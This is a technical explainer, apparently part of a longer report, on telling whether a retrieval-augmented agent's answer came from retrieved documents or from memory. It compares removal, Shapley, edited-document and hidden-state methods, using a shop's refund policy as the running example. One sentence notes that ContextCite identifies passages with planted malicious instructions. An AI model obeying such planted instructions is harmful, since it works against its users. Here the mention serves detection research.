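Models were nearly as likely to store rare facts as popular ones, but were considerably worse at recalling them. Reasoning before answering narrowed the gap but did not close it. A customer's question about headphones does not look much like the policy page where a model might have seen the exception, so the agent may fail to recall the exception even if the model has stored it.

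### Whether larger models will memorise the exceptions

These results support the objection that if the best models have stored nearly every fact in a sample of Wikipedia, the next ones might store the shop's exceptions too. Memory would then supply the right answer when retrieval fails, in edge cases as well as ordinary ones.

Size does help with rare material. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list academic references on 24 topics, which ranged from fields with millions of publications to niches with fewer than 50. They checked the references automatically and scored them from 0 to 1 for accuracy. For 16 of the models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, they fitted this formula:

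quality = σ(*α* log<sub>10</sub> *P* + *β* log<sub>10</sub> *S* + *γ*)

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of publications on the topic, and *α*, *β* and *γ* are constants estimated from the data. The function σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The formula explained 60% of the variation in quality. In the Llama family, a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.22 higher, so a larger model can partly make up for a topic's obscurity.

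But a larger model cannot make up for a complete absence of text. As *S* approaches zero, log<sub>10</sub> *S* falls without limit, and quality goes to zero for a model of any size. Smith and colleagues fitted the formula to academic references, not company rules, so this is only an analogy, but a model still cannot memorise a rule that was never in its training data. Many rules that agents have to apply are internal, such as when staff may waive a fee. Tablan and colleagues consider this normal for companies that deploy agents.

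A company could put its private rules into the training data. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) tested this with Qwen3-32B on a simplified version of τ-bench. After additional training on the policy documents, the model did slightly better than when it had the full policy in its prompt, and its input was 34.8% shorter. Simpler training on 282 examples of the model's own work did worse than putting the policy in the prompt. The policies were not very demanding, since each typically contained only one or two workflows.

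Training of this kind would make memory a better substitute for retrieval until the policy changed. The model would then confidently give the old rule until the company retrained it. Tablan and colleagues, whose company sells an alternative to retraining, say that retraining requires computing infrastructure, risks the loss of the model's earlier abilities, and calls for new evaluation and safety checks with every update. A shop that changes its promotions every month is unlikely to retrain its model each time.

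Public rules change too, and research on memorisation provides little evidence about them. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that do not change. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare knowledge, lists time-dependent and specialised facts among those that models still get wrong, even though larger models do better on average. A model's training data may include versions of an airline's refund page from different years, along with its competitors' pages. Even if the model could recall all of them perfectly, it would need a current document to identify which one applies today.

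## Testing reliance by removing or altering the retrieved documents

The shop's staff can test directly where the agent gets its refund periods, without waiting for a headphones customer. They can take an answer the agent has already given, remove or change one of the documents retrieved for it, and see whether the model still gives the same answer. But when the model has memorised the same rule that the document contains, removing the document and changing it can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model relied on it.

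### The effect of a single document

A language model gives every possible answer some probability. Let *q* be the question, *D* the retrieved documents and *y* the answer that the model gave. The effect of one document *d* is

effect(*d*) = log *p*(*y* | *q*, *D*) − log *p*(*y* | *q*, *D* without *d*)

where log is the natural logarithm. To find each probability, a program feeds the model the original answer one word fragment at a time and multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to the fragments. The model does not write a new answer, so both terms refer to the same words.

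Suppose the model gives the kettle answer, "within 30 days", a probability of 0.82 with the business-account policy and 0.80 without it. (All the probabilities for the shop are invented.)

log 0.82 − log 0.80 ≈ 0.02

The answer was almost as likely without the document, so the document had little effect on it. In another case, an agent reads the consumer policy and correctly tells the headphones customer "14 days". If that answer has a probability of 0.95 with the policy and only 0.02 without it, the effect is about 3.86. The effect can also be negative, meaning that removing the document makes the answer more likely, as would happen if the agent told the customer "30 days" with the 14-day rule in front of it.

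An effect near zero could mean that the model remembered the 30 days or that it found them in another retrieved passage. The staff can check by removing all the documents at once. If the probability stays near 0.80, memory alone was enough to produce the answer.

### Leave-one-out

The simplest method, leave-one-out, applies the formula to each passage. It needs the question, the passages, the answer and a model that reports probabilities, and it returns one score per passage. For *n* passages it takes *n* + 1 model calls, one with all the passages and one with each passage removed. This takes little compute for five passages but a lot for a long policy split into sentences.

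Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combined several shortcuts to reduce the cost:

- They reused the model's computations for the text before the removed passage. This saves about half the arithmetic in theory and made the method 1.6 times faster in practice.
- They removed whole paragraphs first, and tested single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. A paragraph's effect closely matched the sum of its sentences' effects, with a correlation of 0.97.
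- They used a smaller model from the same family to score the larger model's answer. Scores from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with those from one with 70 billion. With 1 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.88.

Together, these shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster in some settings. At that speed, the scores agreed about 10% less well with the evidence people had marked in HotpotQA.

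Using the smaller model to find masked retrieval errors is risky. It has usually memorised less, so it may need a document that the larger model can do without, and an answer the larger model gave from memory would then seem to rely on that document. The high correlations do not rule this out, because most sentences in a long text have little effect on either model. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) takes a different approach to limiting computation, working out how many model calls are enough to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once with a mathematical guarantee.

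### ContextCite

Leave-one-out never removes two passages together. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, removed random groups of passages instead and estimated each passage's effect from the results. The method has the same inputs as leave-one-out and also returns one score per passage:

1. A program decides at random, with a 50% chance for each passage, which passages to keep. It records a 1 for each one kept and a 0 for each one removed.
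2. The model scores the original answer with only those passages present.
3. The program repeats this, typically 32 times.
4. It converts each probability *p* to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which can take any value and so suit a linear formula better than probabilities.
5. It fits a formula that predicts the log-odds from the passages present:

predicted log-odds = *b* + *w*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w<sub>n</sub>v<sub>n</sub>*

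Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is the 1 or 0 for passage *i*, and the weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is that passage's score. If every *v<sub>i</sub>* is 0, only *b* remains, so *b* estimates how likely the answer would be from memory alone.

The fitting technique, LASSO, seeks weights that predict well but penalises large ones, which sets most of them to zero. This suits the problem because an answer usually depends on only a few passages. That is also why 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, when leave-one-out would have needed 99. Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that the method takes 32 times as much computation as writing the original answer. The runs can be done in parallel, and one set can score every statement in the answer.

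ContextCite was tested on up to 1,000 examples from each of three public datasets, using Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 runs, it matched or outperformed leave-one-out and methods based on attention, gradients and text similarity. When malicious instructions were planted in a text, ContextCite ranked the planted passage as the most influential more than 95% of the time.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) later compared how well four methods predict the effect of removing random groups of passages. The comparison used the same three sets with Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, and scored each method by rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering. ContextCite scored between 0.77 and 0.97, AttriBoT between 0.75 and 0.94, and TracLLM, a method for long texts, between 0.64 and 0.82. TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal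 activity, scored between 0.11 and 0.56. Trinh and colleagues point out that this measure favours methods that remove passages themselves. A good score also does not show that a method can identify whether an answer came from memory or from the passages.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For documents, imagine adding the passages to an empty prompt one at a time, in random order, and recording how much each raises the log-probability of the answer when it joins. A passage's Shapley value is the average of that increase over all possible orders:

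φ(*d*) = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ log *p*(*y* | *q*, *S* with *d*) − log *p*(*y* | *q*, *S*) ]

The sum is over every group *S* of the other passages. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the passages in *S* come before *d*.

The scores add up to the total effect of all the documents, and two passages that contribute equally to every group get equal scores. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) lists these among four standard conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies. The price is a model call for every possible group of passages, or 2<sup>*n*</sup> calls:

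| Passages or sentences | Leave-one-out | ContextCite | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 32 | 1,048,576 |
| 98 | 99 | 32 | about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> |

Computing exact Shapley values for an agent that reads five passages therefore takes 32 runs, the same number ContextCite usually uses. Longer inputs require estimates from a sample of groups. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with one such estimator, Kernel SHAP, and found that ContextCite identified more influential passages, especially with few runs. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses attribution to discard unhelpful passages, favours Shapley values over leave-one-out when accuracy matters, but describes leave-one-out as reasonable when computing power is limited.

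Some Shapley methods that need less compute measure how well each source supports the answer, not whether the model relied on it. In *MaxShapley* (2025), a language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point, and a program computes exact Shapley values from those ratings. A policy that gives 30 days would get credit for the kettle answer even if the model had ignored the policy.

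### Passages that repeat or depend on one another

Companies often state a rule in several places. Suppose the agent retrieves both the consumer policy and a help page that repeats the 14-day exception. The answer "14 days" has a probability of 0.95 if at least one of these documents is present and 0.02 if neither is. Removing just one changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, although the answer depends on having at least one of them. Shapley values split the total effect on log-probability, 3.86, equally and give each document 1.93.

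If ten copies shared the credit, each would score only 0.39, and someone looking for one influential document might overlook them all. ContextCite can also have trouble with copies, because when there are four, a random selection removes all of them only one time in 16, or about twice in 32 runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that their linear formula fails in such cases, and suggest checking its predictions on a few removals left out of the fitting.

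Documents repeat facts often enough to distort published tests. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) used 157 facts from long documents, chosen because the experimenters could locate every occurrence. Hiding all copies of a fact instead of just one changed the results by more than 22 percentage points. The paper also examined a benchmark whose makers had filtered out ambiguous questions. The filter kept 68% of the questions without a repeated fact but only 37% of those with one, so a method could do well on that benchmark and still fail on a company's repetitive documents.

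Documents can also depend on each other. To tell a customer of the fictional bank how long he must wait for a new debit card, the agent needs one document that places his account in the entry tier and another that gives that tier's waiting period. Removing either one makes the answer unlikely. Leave-one-out then assigns each document the full effect, so the two scores add up to twice the effect of removing both.

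*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies Shapley values to retrieved documents, but calls it unrealistic to treat them as independent because documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap. The staff should therefore first group the passages that contain the same rule, then remove each group as a unit.

### Inputs that no longer make sense

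Removing text can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text that says John lives in Boston and Charlie lives in New York, then adds, "He sometimes visits San Francisco". Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. If a tester deleted the heading "Opened headphones" from the shop's policy, the 14-day limit beneath it might appear to apply to everything.

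Earlier sentences in the answer can also hide its reliance on a document. Suppose the agent writes "The refund period is 30 days. You can therefore still return the kettle." If a program removes the refund policy but scores only the second sentence, the model can still infer that sentence from the first, which remains in place. The policy then gets a low score even though the conclusion depends on it. The tester can avoid this by scoring the 30-day figure where it first appears.

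Instructions can distort the result in the opposite direction. A model told to use only the retrieved text may decline to answer when that text is missing, as *In RAG We Trust?* found. The original answer then becomes very unlikely and the formula gives a large effect, even if the model had memorised the figure and declined only because of the instruction. Repeating the test with a looser instruction can reveal this, although the looser instruction may itself make the model rely more on memory.

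### When memory and the document would both be enough

The hardest case for removal is one in which nothing has gone wrong with the search. Suppose the agent finds the consumer policy and answers "within 30 days" with a probability of 0.97. Without the policy, the probability is 0.80:

log 0.97 − log 0.80 ≈ 0.19

This score is close to the maximum for this question, even though it is far below the 3.86 for the headphones answer. The model gives the answer a probability of 0.80 from memory alone, and a probability cannot exceed 1, so no document could score more than about 0.22 here, however carefully the model read it.

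The same change looks larger on ContextCite's log-odds scale. The odds of the answer rise from 4 to 1 to about 32 to 1, an effect of 2.09, compared with 0.13 for the business-account policy. But this rise does not show whether the model would have followed the policy or its memory if the two had disagreed. Exactly these probabilities could come from a model that copies the figure from the policy, or from one that recalls 30 days and gives that answer a higher probability because the policy agrees.

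The difference matters when the shop shortens its refund period, because the model that copies will give the new figure and the one that recalls may not. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ContextCite can give a low score to a passage that supports the answer if the model has already memorised the fact.

Trinh and colleagues examined this problem by controlling what the models knew. They trained three models further on a collection of cybersecurity documents, then asked 1,987 questions with six passages each, three from that collection and three from documents they had left out of the training. The attribution methods ranked the same passages quite differently after the training, with agreement between the old and new rankings of only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings.

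They regard this as a failure because they think a passage contributes the same knowledge whether or not the model has memorised it. But a score that measures reliance should fall when the model no longer needs the passage. A more worrying result is that no method did noticeably better than chance when they adapted the scores to predict which passages came from the training collection. This test is indirect, though, because a model can have been trained on a passage and still use the retrieved copy to answer.

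### Changing the document instead of removing it

The staff can separate the two explanations by changing "30 days" to "45 days" in the consumer policy and asking about the kettle again. A model that reads the figure from the policy will answer 45, and one that answers from memory will still say 30. If the staff removed the policy instead, the model could still answer from memory, and they wouldn't learn which source it uses when it has both.

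This test needs a document that contains the figure, and it gives a category instead of a score. The model must generate one new answer per edit, but the test doesn't require access to its probabilities. The method is adapted from Longpre and colleagues, who altered passages in 2021 to study conflicts between passages and memorised knowledge. Here it is used to find the source of a particular answer.

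Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested reliance on retrieved text using 800 questions from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, with five Wikipedia passages each. When a number, usually a date, appeared in both the answer and the passages, they replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. If the model gave the false number, they counted its original answer as drawn from the passages. If it repeated the original number, they attributed the answer to memory.

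Across five Qwen2.5 models, the share of answers attributed to memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion). For Llama 3.1 8B it was 15.7%. The retrieved text contained the right figure for every answer attributed to memory, so neither measuring retrieval recall nor checking the answer would have identified these cases.

Qwen2.5 7B could produce 220 of the tested figures without any documents, but when given edited passages, it followed them in 191 of those cases. A high closed-book probability, like the 0.80 for the kettle, is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored the policy.

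Abbas and colleagues then checked whether other attribution methods could have predicted the results of the edits. They report each method's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen answer from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen answer from the retrieved text. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, six models | 0.54–0.67 |
| ContextCite with 64 runs, one model | 0.51 |
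| Removing all passages, six models | 0.62–0.75 |
| Comparing predictions at the disputed figure with and without all passages, six models | 0.70–0.88 |

Focusing on the disputed figure helps because the other words in a sentence are mostly easy to predict whichever document the model is given. But even this comparison mainly detects whether the model had memorised the figure. For Qwen2.5 7B, it scored 0.78 overall but only 0.65 on figures the model could produce without the document, where either memory or the text could have supplied the answer. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the method is not accurate enough to flag answers in practice.

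The evidence against ContextCite is weaker than the table suggests. It comes from one model with only 35 answers attributed to memory, and the error range is 0.41 to 0.61. The comparison also assumes the edited-document test is correct, but that test has weaknesses too.

### What an edited document leaves open

An edit can change how the model treats the text. If the model still answers 30 after reading "45 days", it may have ignored the policy from the start, or it may have read the policy, found the new figure implausible and rejected it. In the second case, the model would have used the unedited policy normally. Wu and colleagues had already shown that models reject figures more often the further they are from the remembered ones, and Abbas and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the size of the edit:

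| Change to the date | Attributed to memory, Qwen2.5 7B | Attributed to memory, Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The original answers were the same in every row, so their real sources cannot have changed. The extra cases in the lower rows must come from the models' reaction to the edits. Small, plausible edits are therefore the safest. The 13.3% and 15.7% quoted above used the middle setting, so they are probably too high.

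Larger models may notice the edit. In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5 14B reported the false number but also gave the one it remembered and said the source seemed wrong. Smaller Qwen models almost never did this. Abbas and colleagues tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters, so they could not establish how often today's leading models would object. An altered shop policy should provoke fewer objections than a false historical date, because a shop could plausibly allow 45 days.

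Even an edit that leaves the facts unchanged can affect which documents a model cites. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) labelled documents as written by a human or by a language model. The labels changed citation quality by 3% to 18% for Mistral, Llama 3 and GPT-4, and all three models were more inclined to cite documents labelled as human-written. If a test edit made a policy look less official, the model might give it less weight for that reason alone.

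A tester also can't simply ask the model for one answer from the passage and another from memory. *DisentQA* (Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to give both. When asked about a man on *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*, the model gave Scott Disick as its answer from memory. After the experimenters replaced the name in the passage with Jason Momoa, its answer from memory changed to Kanye West. The model's memory had not changed, so the passage was influencing the supposedly independent answer.

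If a tester changes a fact in one place but leaves it in another, a model can seem to answer from memory when it has read the original. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the passages but not their titles, so a passage about an Olympic Games could give the year as 2029 under the heading "2016 Summer Olympics". A model that answered "2016" might have read the heading. In 31% to 95% of the cases first attributed to memory, depending on the model, the original number was still visible in a title or in the question. Correcting this roughly halved the share of answers attributed to memory. A tester who changes the shop's refund period would also have to change "one month" in the help page and any worked example that counts 30 days from a purchase.

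Between 19% and 24% of the answers in the study contained neither the original number nor the false one, and Abbas and colleagues could not tell whether these answers would have changed the rates. They asked three people to judge 120 cases from the largest Qwen model without seeing the automatic labels. The judges' majority verdict matched the automatic label 82.8% of the time. In most disagreements, the answer followed the edited text, often while objecting to it, but the judges attributed it to memory.

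An answer of 45 shows that the model follows the policy when the policy disagrees with its memory, but not that the model needed the policy to answer 30 or used the rest of the page. A model can copy a new general period and still miss the exception for headphones, so a tester who is worried about the exception has to edit it and ask about headphones.

### Sampling noise and models that hide their probabilities

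Many commercial models do not provide the probability of a given answer, so the methods cannot be used in their standard form. The tester can instead ask the same question repeatedly, with and without the document, and count how often "30 days" appears. These counts are noisy because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

Detecting small effects takes an impractical number of runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.82 and 0.80 at the usual 5% significance level, the tester would need about 6,000 runs with the business-account policy and 6,000 without it. Detecting the difference between 0.97 and 0.80 would take about 50 of each. Editing the policy usually requires far fewer runs, because a model that relies on it should switch from nearly always answering 30 to nearly always answering 45, which five or ten runs would show.

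Many systems let the tester reduce randomness by making the model always choose its most likely next word. This makes runs more repeatable but can hide real effects, because if the probability of the answer "30 days" fell from 97% to 80%, the model would still give that answer every time.

ContextCite chooses passages at random, which adds another source of noise. Two sets of 32 runs will give somewhat different scores, so a tester can repeat the procedure with a new random selection to see whether the ranking stays the same.

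### Auditing one answer

A tester who wants to know whether the kettle answer came from the shop's documents could proceed as follows:

1. Save the complete final input, including the instructions, the customer's question and every retrieved passage in its original order. Keep it fixed throughout, because letting the agent search again would change more than one thing at a time.
2. Pick out the part of the answer that decides the case, here "30", and find every passage that contains it or implies it. If there is none, as with the business-account policy, the answer did not come from a stated rule, and the search needs checking whatever the later steps show.
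3. Ask the question without any documents, under an instruction that allows the model to use its own knowledge. If it regularly answers 30, memory could have supplied the figure.
4. Remove the passages that contain the rule, all together, and compare the probability of "30" before and after. If the model hides its probabilities, compare counts from repeated runs. A large drop suggests reliance, provided that the model did not simply decline to answer. A small drop is inconclusive if the model passed step 3.
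5. Restore the passages, change the period to 45 days everywhere it appears, and ask five to ten times. Repeat with another plausible figure, such as 25. If no passage contained a period, add the consumer policy with the altered figure, which at least tests whether the model would follow the right document if it had it.
6. As a control, change a detail that should not matter, such as the shop's telephone number, and ask the same number of times. If the refund period changes here too, the model's answers are too unstable for the test.
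7. If the answers follow both altered figures, treat the original answer as reliant on the text. If they stay at 30, look for a copy that escaped editing and for signs that the model noticed the change, and otherwise treat the answer as coming from memory. Then ask about opened headphones with the original documents restored.

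## Detecting reliance from the model's internal activity

Editing a policy shows whether a model follows the document or its memory when the two disagree, but the edit can also change how the model treats the text. Some researchers leave the documents unchanged and examine the model's internal activity as it writes. This activity may differ depending on whether the model copied "within 30 days" from the document or recalled it, even though the words are the same.

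In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase to mean the difficulty of distinguishing such answers by their output alone.

The methods mostly use the model's vectors for each word fragment, called *hidden states*. Three of them, MIRAGE, ReDeEP and Computational Reality Monitoring, take different approaches to the problem.

### MIRAGE

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced MIRAGE, which derives citations from the model's computation instead of asking the model to cite. For the headphones answer "within 14 days", it would work like this:

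1. A program feeds the model its own answer one fragment at a time, once with the retrieved documents and once without. At each position it records the probability of every possible next fragment.
2. It measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ at position *i*, using a formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where the sum covers every fragment *v* in the model's vocabulary:

   *m<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *P*<sub>with</sub>(*v*) log [ *P*<sub>with</sub>(*v*) / *P*<sub>without</sub>(*v*) ]

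3. It keeps the fragments whose score is at least one standard deviation above the answer's average. "Days" should score low, because the model would expect that word anyway, and "14" should score high.
4. For each fragment it keeps, it finds what the model would have written there without documents, in this case "30". It then calculates how much the gap between the probabilities of "14" and "30" would change if each fragment of the retrieved text changed slightly. This rate of change is called a gradient.
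5. It cites the documents that contain the fragments with the largest gradients, either the top three or the top 5%.

Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE's results with human judgments on 1,144 examples from XOR-AttriQA, a set of short factual answers in five languages. MIRAGE matched the human judgments in 79.0% to 86.7% of cases on average, depending on the thresholds. A separate model with 11 billion parameters, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, matched them in 84.2% of cases with English translations and 68.0% without them.

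But the human judges decided whether each document supported the answer, not whether the model had used it. If the model recalled a fact from memory that the document also contained, a perfect measure of reliance would not match the judges' labels. The agreement rate therefore shows that most of MIRAGE's citations are plausible, but not that they are faithful.

One example suggests that MIRAGE responds to more than shared vocabulary. When asked how a library bar code sets off an alarm, the model Zephyr 7B wrote that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms. A retrieved document instead describes using a code to stop the siren after an accidental alarm. Zephyr and the 11-billion-parameter judge both cited this document, but MIRAGE cited nothing. In another run, Zephyr wrote that a password can cancel the alarm, and MIRAGE cited the document.

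The kettle answer is harder for this method to handle. Steps 1 to 3 amount to removing all the documents at once, so they have the same weakness as other removal methods. If the consumer policy raises the probability of "30" only from 0.80 to 0.97, the shift may be too small to pass step 3. Even if it passed, the model would also have written "30" without documents, so step 4 would compare "30" with itself. The gap would always be zero, so the formula as written would assign zero influence to every passage.

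The edited-document test by Abbas and colleagues supports the same conclusion, because a comparison much like MIRAGE's first steps did worse on figures the model could produce from memory.

### ReDeEP

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) tries to measure reading and recall separately. Some attention heads copy from the text and feed-forward layers add memorised associations, so the method gives each kind of component its own score.

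The *external context score* measures how closely the model's output matches the text that a head attends to. For each fragment of the answer, the program takes the 10% of retrieved fragments to which the head gives the most attention and averages their final hidden states into a vector **e**. It then compares **e** with the hidden state **x** at the current position in the answer:

*E* = **e** · **x** / (|**e**| |**x**|)

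The *parametric knowledge score* measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction. The program converts the hidden states before and after the layer into probabilities for the next fragment, *q*<sub>before</sub> and *q*<sub>after</sub>. It then measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of the formula in MIRAGE:

*P* = JSD(*q*<sub>before</sub>, *q*<sub>after</sub>)

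ReDeEP averages both scores over the answer and combines them, using the layers and heads that best predicted errors in earlier data:

*H* = *α* Σ<sub>layers</sub> *P* − *β* Σ<sub>heads</sub> *E*

The positive constants *α* and *β* come from fitting the formula to labelled answers. A high *H* means the feed-forward layers contributed a lot and the heads drew little on the text. Sun and colleagues call the two scores intuitive proxies that may not be exact.

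The ReDeEP paper tested its method on RAGTruth, a set of answers in which people had marked every statement that the retrieved text contradicted or did not support. In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores on answers without such statements. The later feed-forward layers had higher knowledge scores on answers with such statements.

The detection results use AUC, another name for the AUROC in the previous section. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1. Across three Llama models and two versions of the method, ReDeEP's AUC on RAGTruth ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. The best competing method for each model scored 0.02 to 0.04 lower.

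*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) reports similar results on RAGTruth, with AUCs of 0.73 to 0.81 for four models. On another dataset, HalluRAG, ReDeEP scored only 0.68 to 0.79. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty, which ignores where an answer came from, did better than ReDeEP on all three models tested there.

Yeh and colleagues also object that Sun and colleagues linked their scores to errors but never showed that the scores track how much a model uses the retrieved text. Yeh and colleagues compared their own two scores with and without retrieved documents. In all four models, the context score was higher with the documents and the memory score was higher without them. The scores therefore move in the right direction on average over more than 65,000 word fragments, but they could still misclassify many individual answers.

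Neither paper tests the cases that matter most here. ReDeEP assumes that the retrieved document is accurate and relevant, so it excludes masked retrieval errors. If the agent had the consumer policy but answered "30 days" from memory, RAGTruth's judges would have marked the answer as supported, and it would have counted as a good answer. The context score might also be high, because a "30" in the answer probably resembles a "30" in the policy whether or not the model copied it.

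### Computational Reality Monitoring

Yu and colleagues took the name of their method from psychology, where reality monitoring is how people tell what they perceived from what they imagined. Computational Reality Monitoring, or CRM, compares the model's hidden states with and without a document:

1. The program runs the model on the same request twice, with the document and without it.
2. At each chosen layer *ℓ*, it takes the hidden state at the last position from both runs and subtracts one from the other.
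3. It projects the difference on a direction **v**<sub>*ℓ*</sub>, which gives one number per layer:

   LTS<sub>*ℓ*</sub> = (**h**<sub>*ℓ*</sub><sup>with</sup> − **h**<sub>*ℓ*</sub><sup>without</sup>) · **v**<sub>*ℓ*</sub>

4. A simple classifier combines the numbers from all the chosen layers into a score.

LTS stands for latent trajectory shift. **v**<sub>*ℓ*</sub> is the direction along which the differences vary most in a calibration set of 100 passages.

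The classifier learns to recognise whether the document was probably in the model's training data. Yu and colleagues had no labels showing whether the model read or recalled its answer, so the classifier does not learn to tell these apart. A document's presence in the training data makes recall possible, but the model may still read the answer from the copy in its context. Yu and colleagues state that CRM does not certify the source of any individual answer.

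They asked nine model variants to continue 250 short Wikipedia passages each. They treated the half from before March 2017 as training data and the half from after February 2018 as unseen. The table compares CRM with likelihood baselines and a static probe. The likelihood baselines measure how predictable the document is to the model, and the table gives the best of three for each model. The static probe uses the model's hidden state for the document alone, without comparing two runs.

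| Model | Likelihood baseline (AUC) | Static probe (AUC) | CRM (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
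| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

CRM's AUCs of 0.71 to 0.95 are far above the likelihood baselines' 0.55 to 0.60, but the static probe beat CRM on both Llama models. The results also seem sensitive to details of the set-up, since the paper elsewhere reports an AUC of 0.957 for Llama 3.1 8B on the same kind of task.

A classifier could do well on this test by recognising topics that are more common in older passages. To check for this, Yu and colleagues paired each older passage with the most similar newer one and repeated the test on three models. CRM's AUC fell by 0.058 for Llama and 0.004 for Qwen, and rose by 0.020 for Mistral. The control was worth doing because a cruder measure, which uses the size of the difference but ignores its direction, fell from 0.929 to 0.580 on Mistral.

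Matching topics does not remove the difference in dates. Two articles about football clubs can still mention different seasons, so CRM may partly detect how recent a passage is. The labels are also uncertain, because all nine models came out in 2024 and may have trained on many of the newer passages. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their labels indicate likely exposure, not verified training data.

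On a benchmark called MIMIR, CRM's AUC fell to between 0.485 and 0.552, no better than guessing. Yu and colleagues blame the benchmark's design, which they say draws its training documents and its unseen documents from different collections. This explanation is puzzling, because a difference between the collections should have given the classifier an extra clue. Yu and colleagues attribute CRM's AUCs of 0.84 to 0.97 on BookMIA, a set of book extracts, to a clear boundary between the two groups of books. CRM might instead have failed on MIMIR because it depends on clues, such as dates, that the other sets happen to contain.

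Even a perfect version of CRM could mislead the shop. The shop's consumer policy is private, so CRM should correctly classify it as text the model had not trained on. But the model learned the 30-day convention from other shops' policies and could still answer from memory. Yu and colleagues note that an unseen document may resemble training text closely enough to trigger recall. The opposite mistake is also possible. An airline's public refund page may have been in the training data, even if the model answers from the retrieved copy.

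### A probe trained on answers with a known source

A classifier that detects the source of an answer needs training examples whose source is known. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) created these by making only one source available at a time. The researchers took passages from Wikipedia and tested whether a model could supply a name from each passage without seeing it. They removed the name from the passage if the model could supply it, so that the model had to recall it, and otherwise left the name in for the model to read.

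This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Brink and colleagues then trained *probes*, small classifiers that take hidden states as input, to distinguish recalled names from names the model had read. On macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, the best probes scored between 0.955 and 0.961 for Llama and Mistral and 0.949 for Qwen. Classifiers given only the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so wording accounted for some of the probes' performance but not most of it.

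The probes also worked on two public question sets, with accuracies of 0.92 to 0.99. When a model answered from the wrong source, its error rate rose by up to 70%, although answering from the right source did not guarantee a correct answer.

These labels are much closer to reliance than CRM's, but every training example had only one source for the answer. The shop most needs help when the answer is available from both the policy and memory, as it is for the kettle. A probe could score well by detecting whether the name appears in the passage, without detecting whether the model took it from there. Brink and colleagues also excluded numbers and dates, so the probes were not trained on anything like a refund period.

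### Correlation and cause

A hidden state can contain information the model does not use for its answer. For example, a probe may detect that the policy contains "30" even if the model would have written "30" without the policy. To show that a signal reflects reliance, researchers have to change something and observe the effect on the answer.

Sun and colleagues did part of this by adding noise to the attention of the heads that copy text and amplifying the feed-forward layers they had linked to errors. Both changes affected the probability of well-supported answers more than the same changes to other heads and layers did. These components therefore matter to such answers in general, but the experiment does not show that a high ReDeEP score identifies the source of a particular answer.

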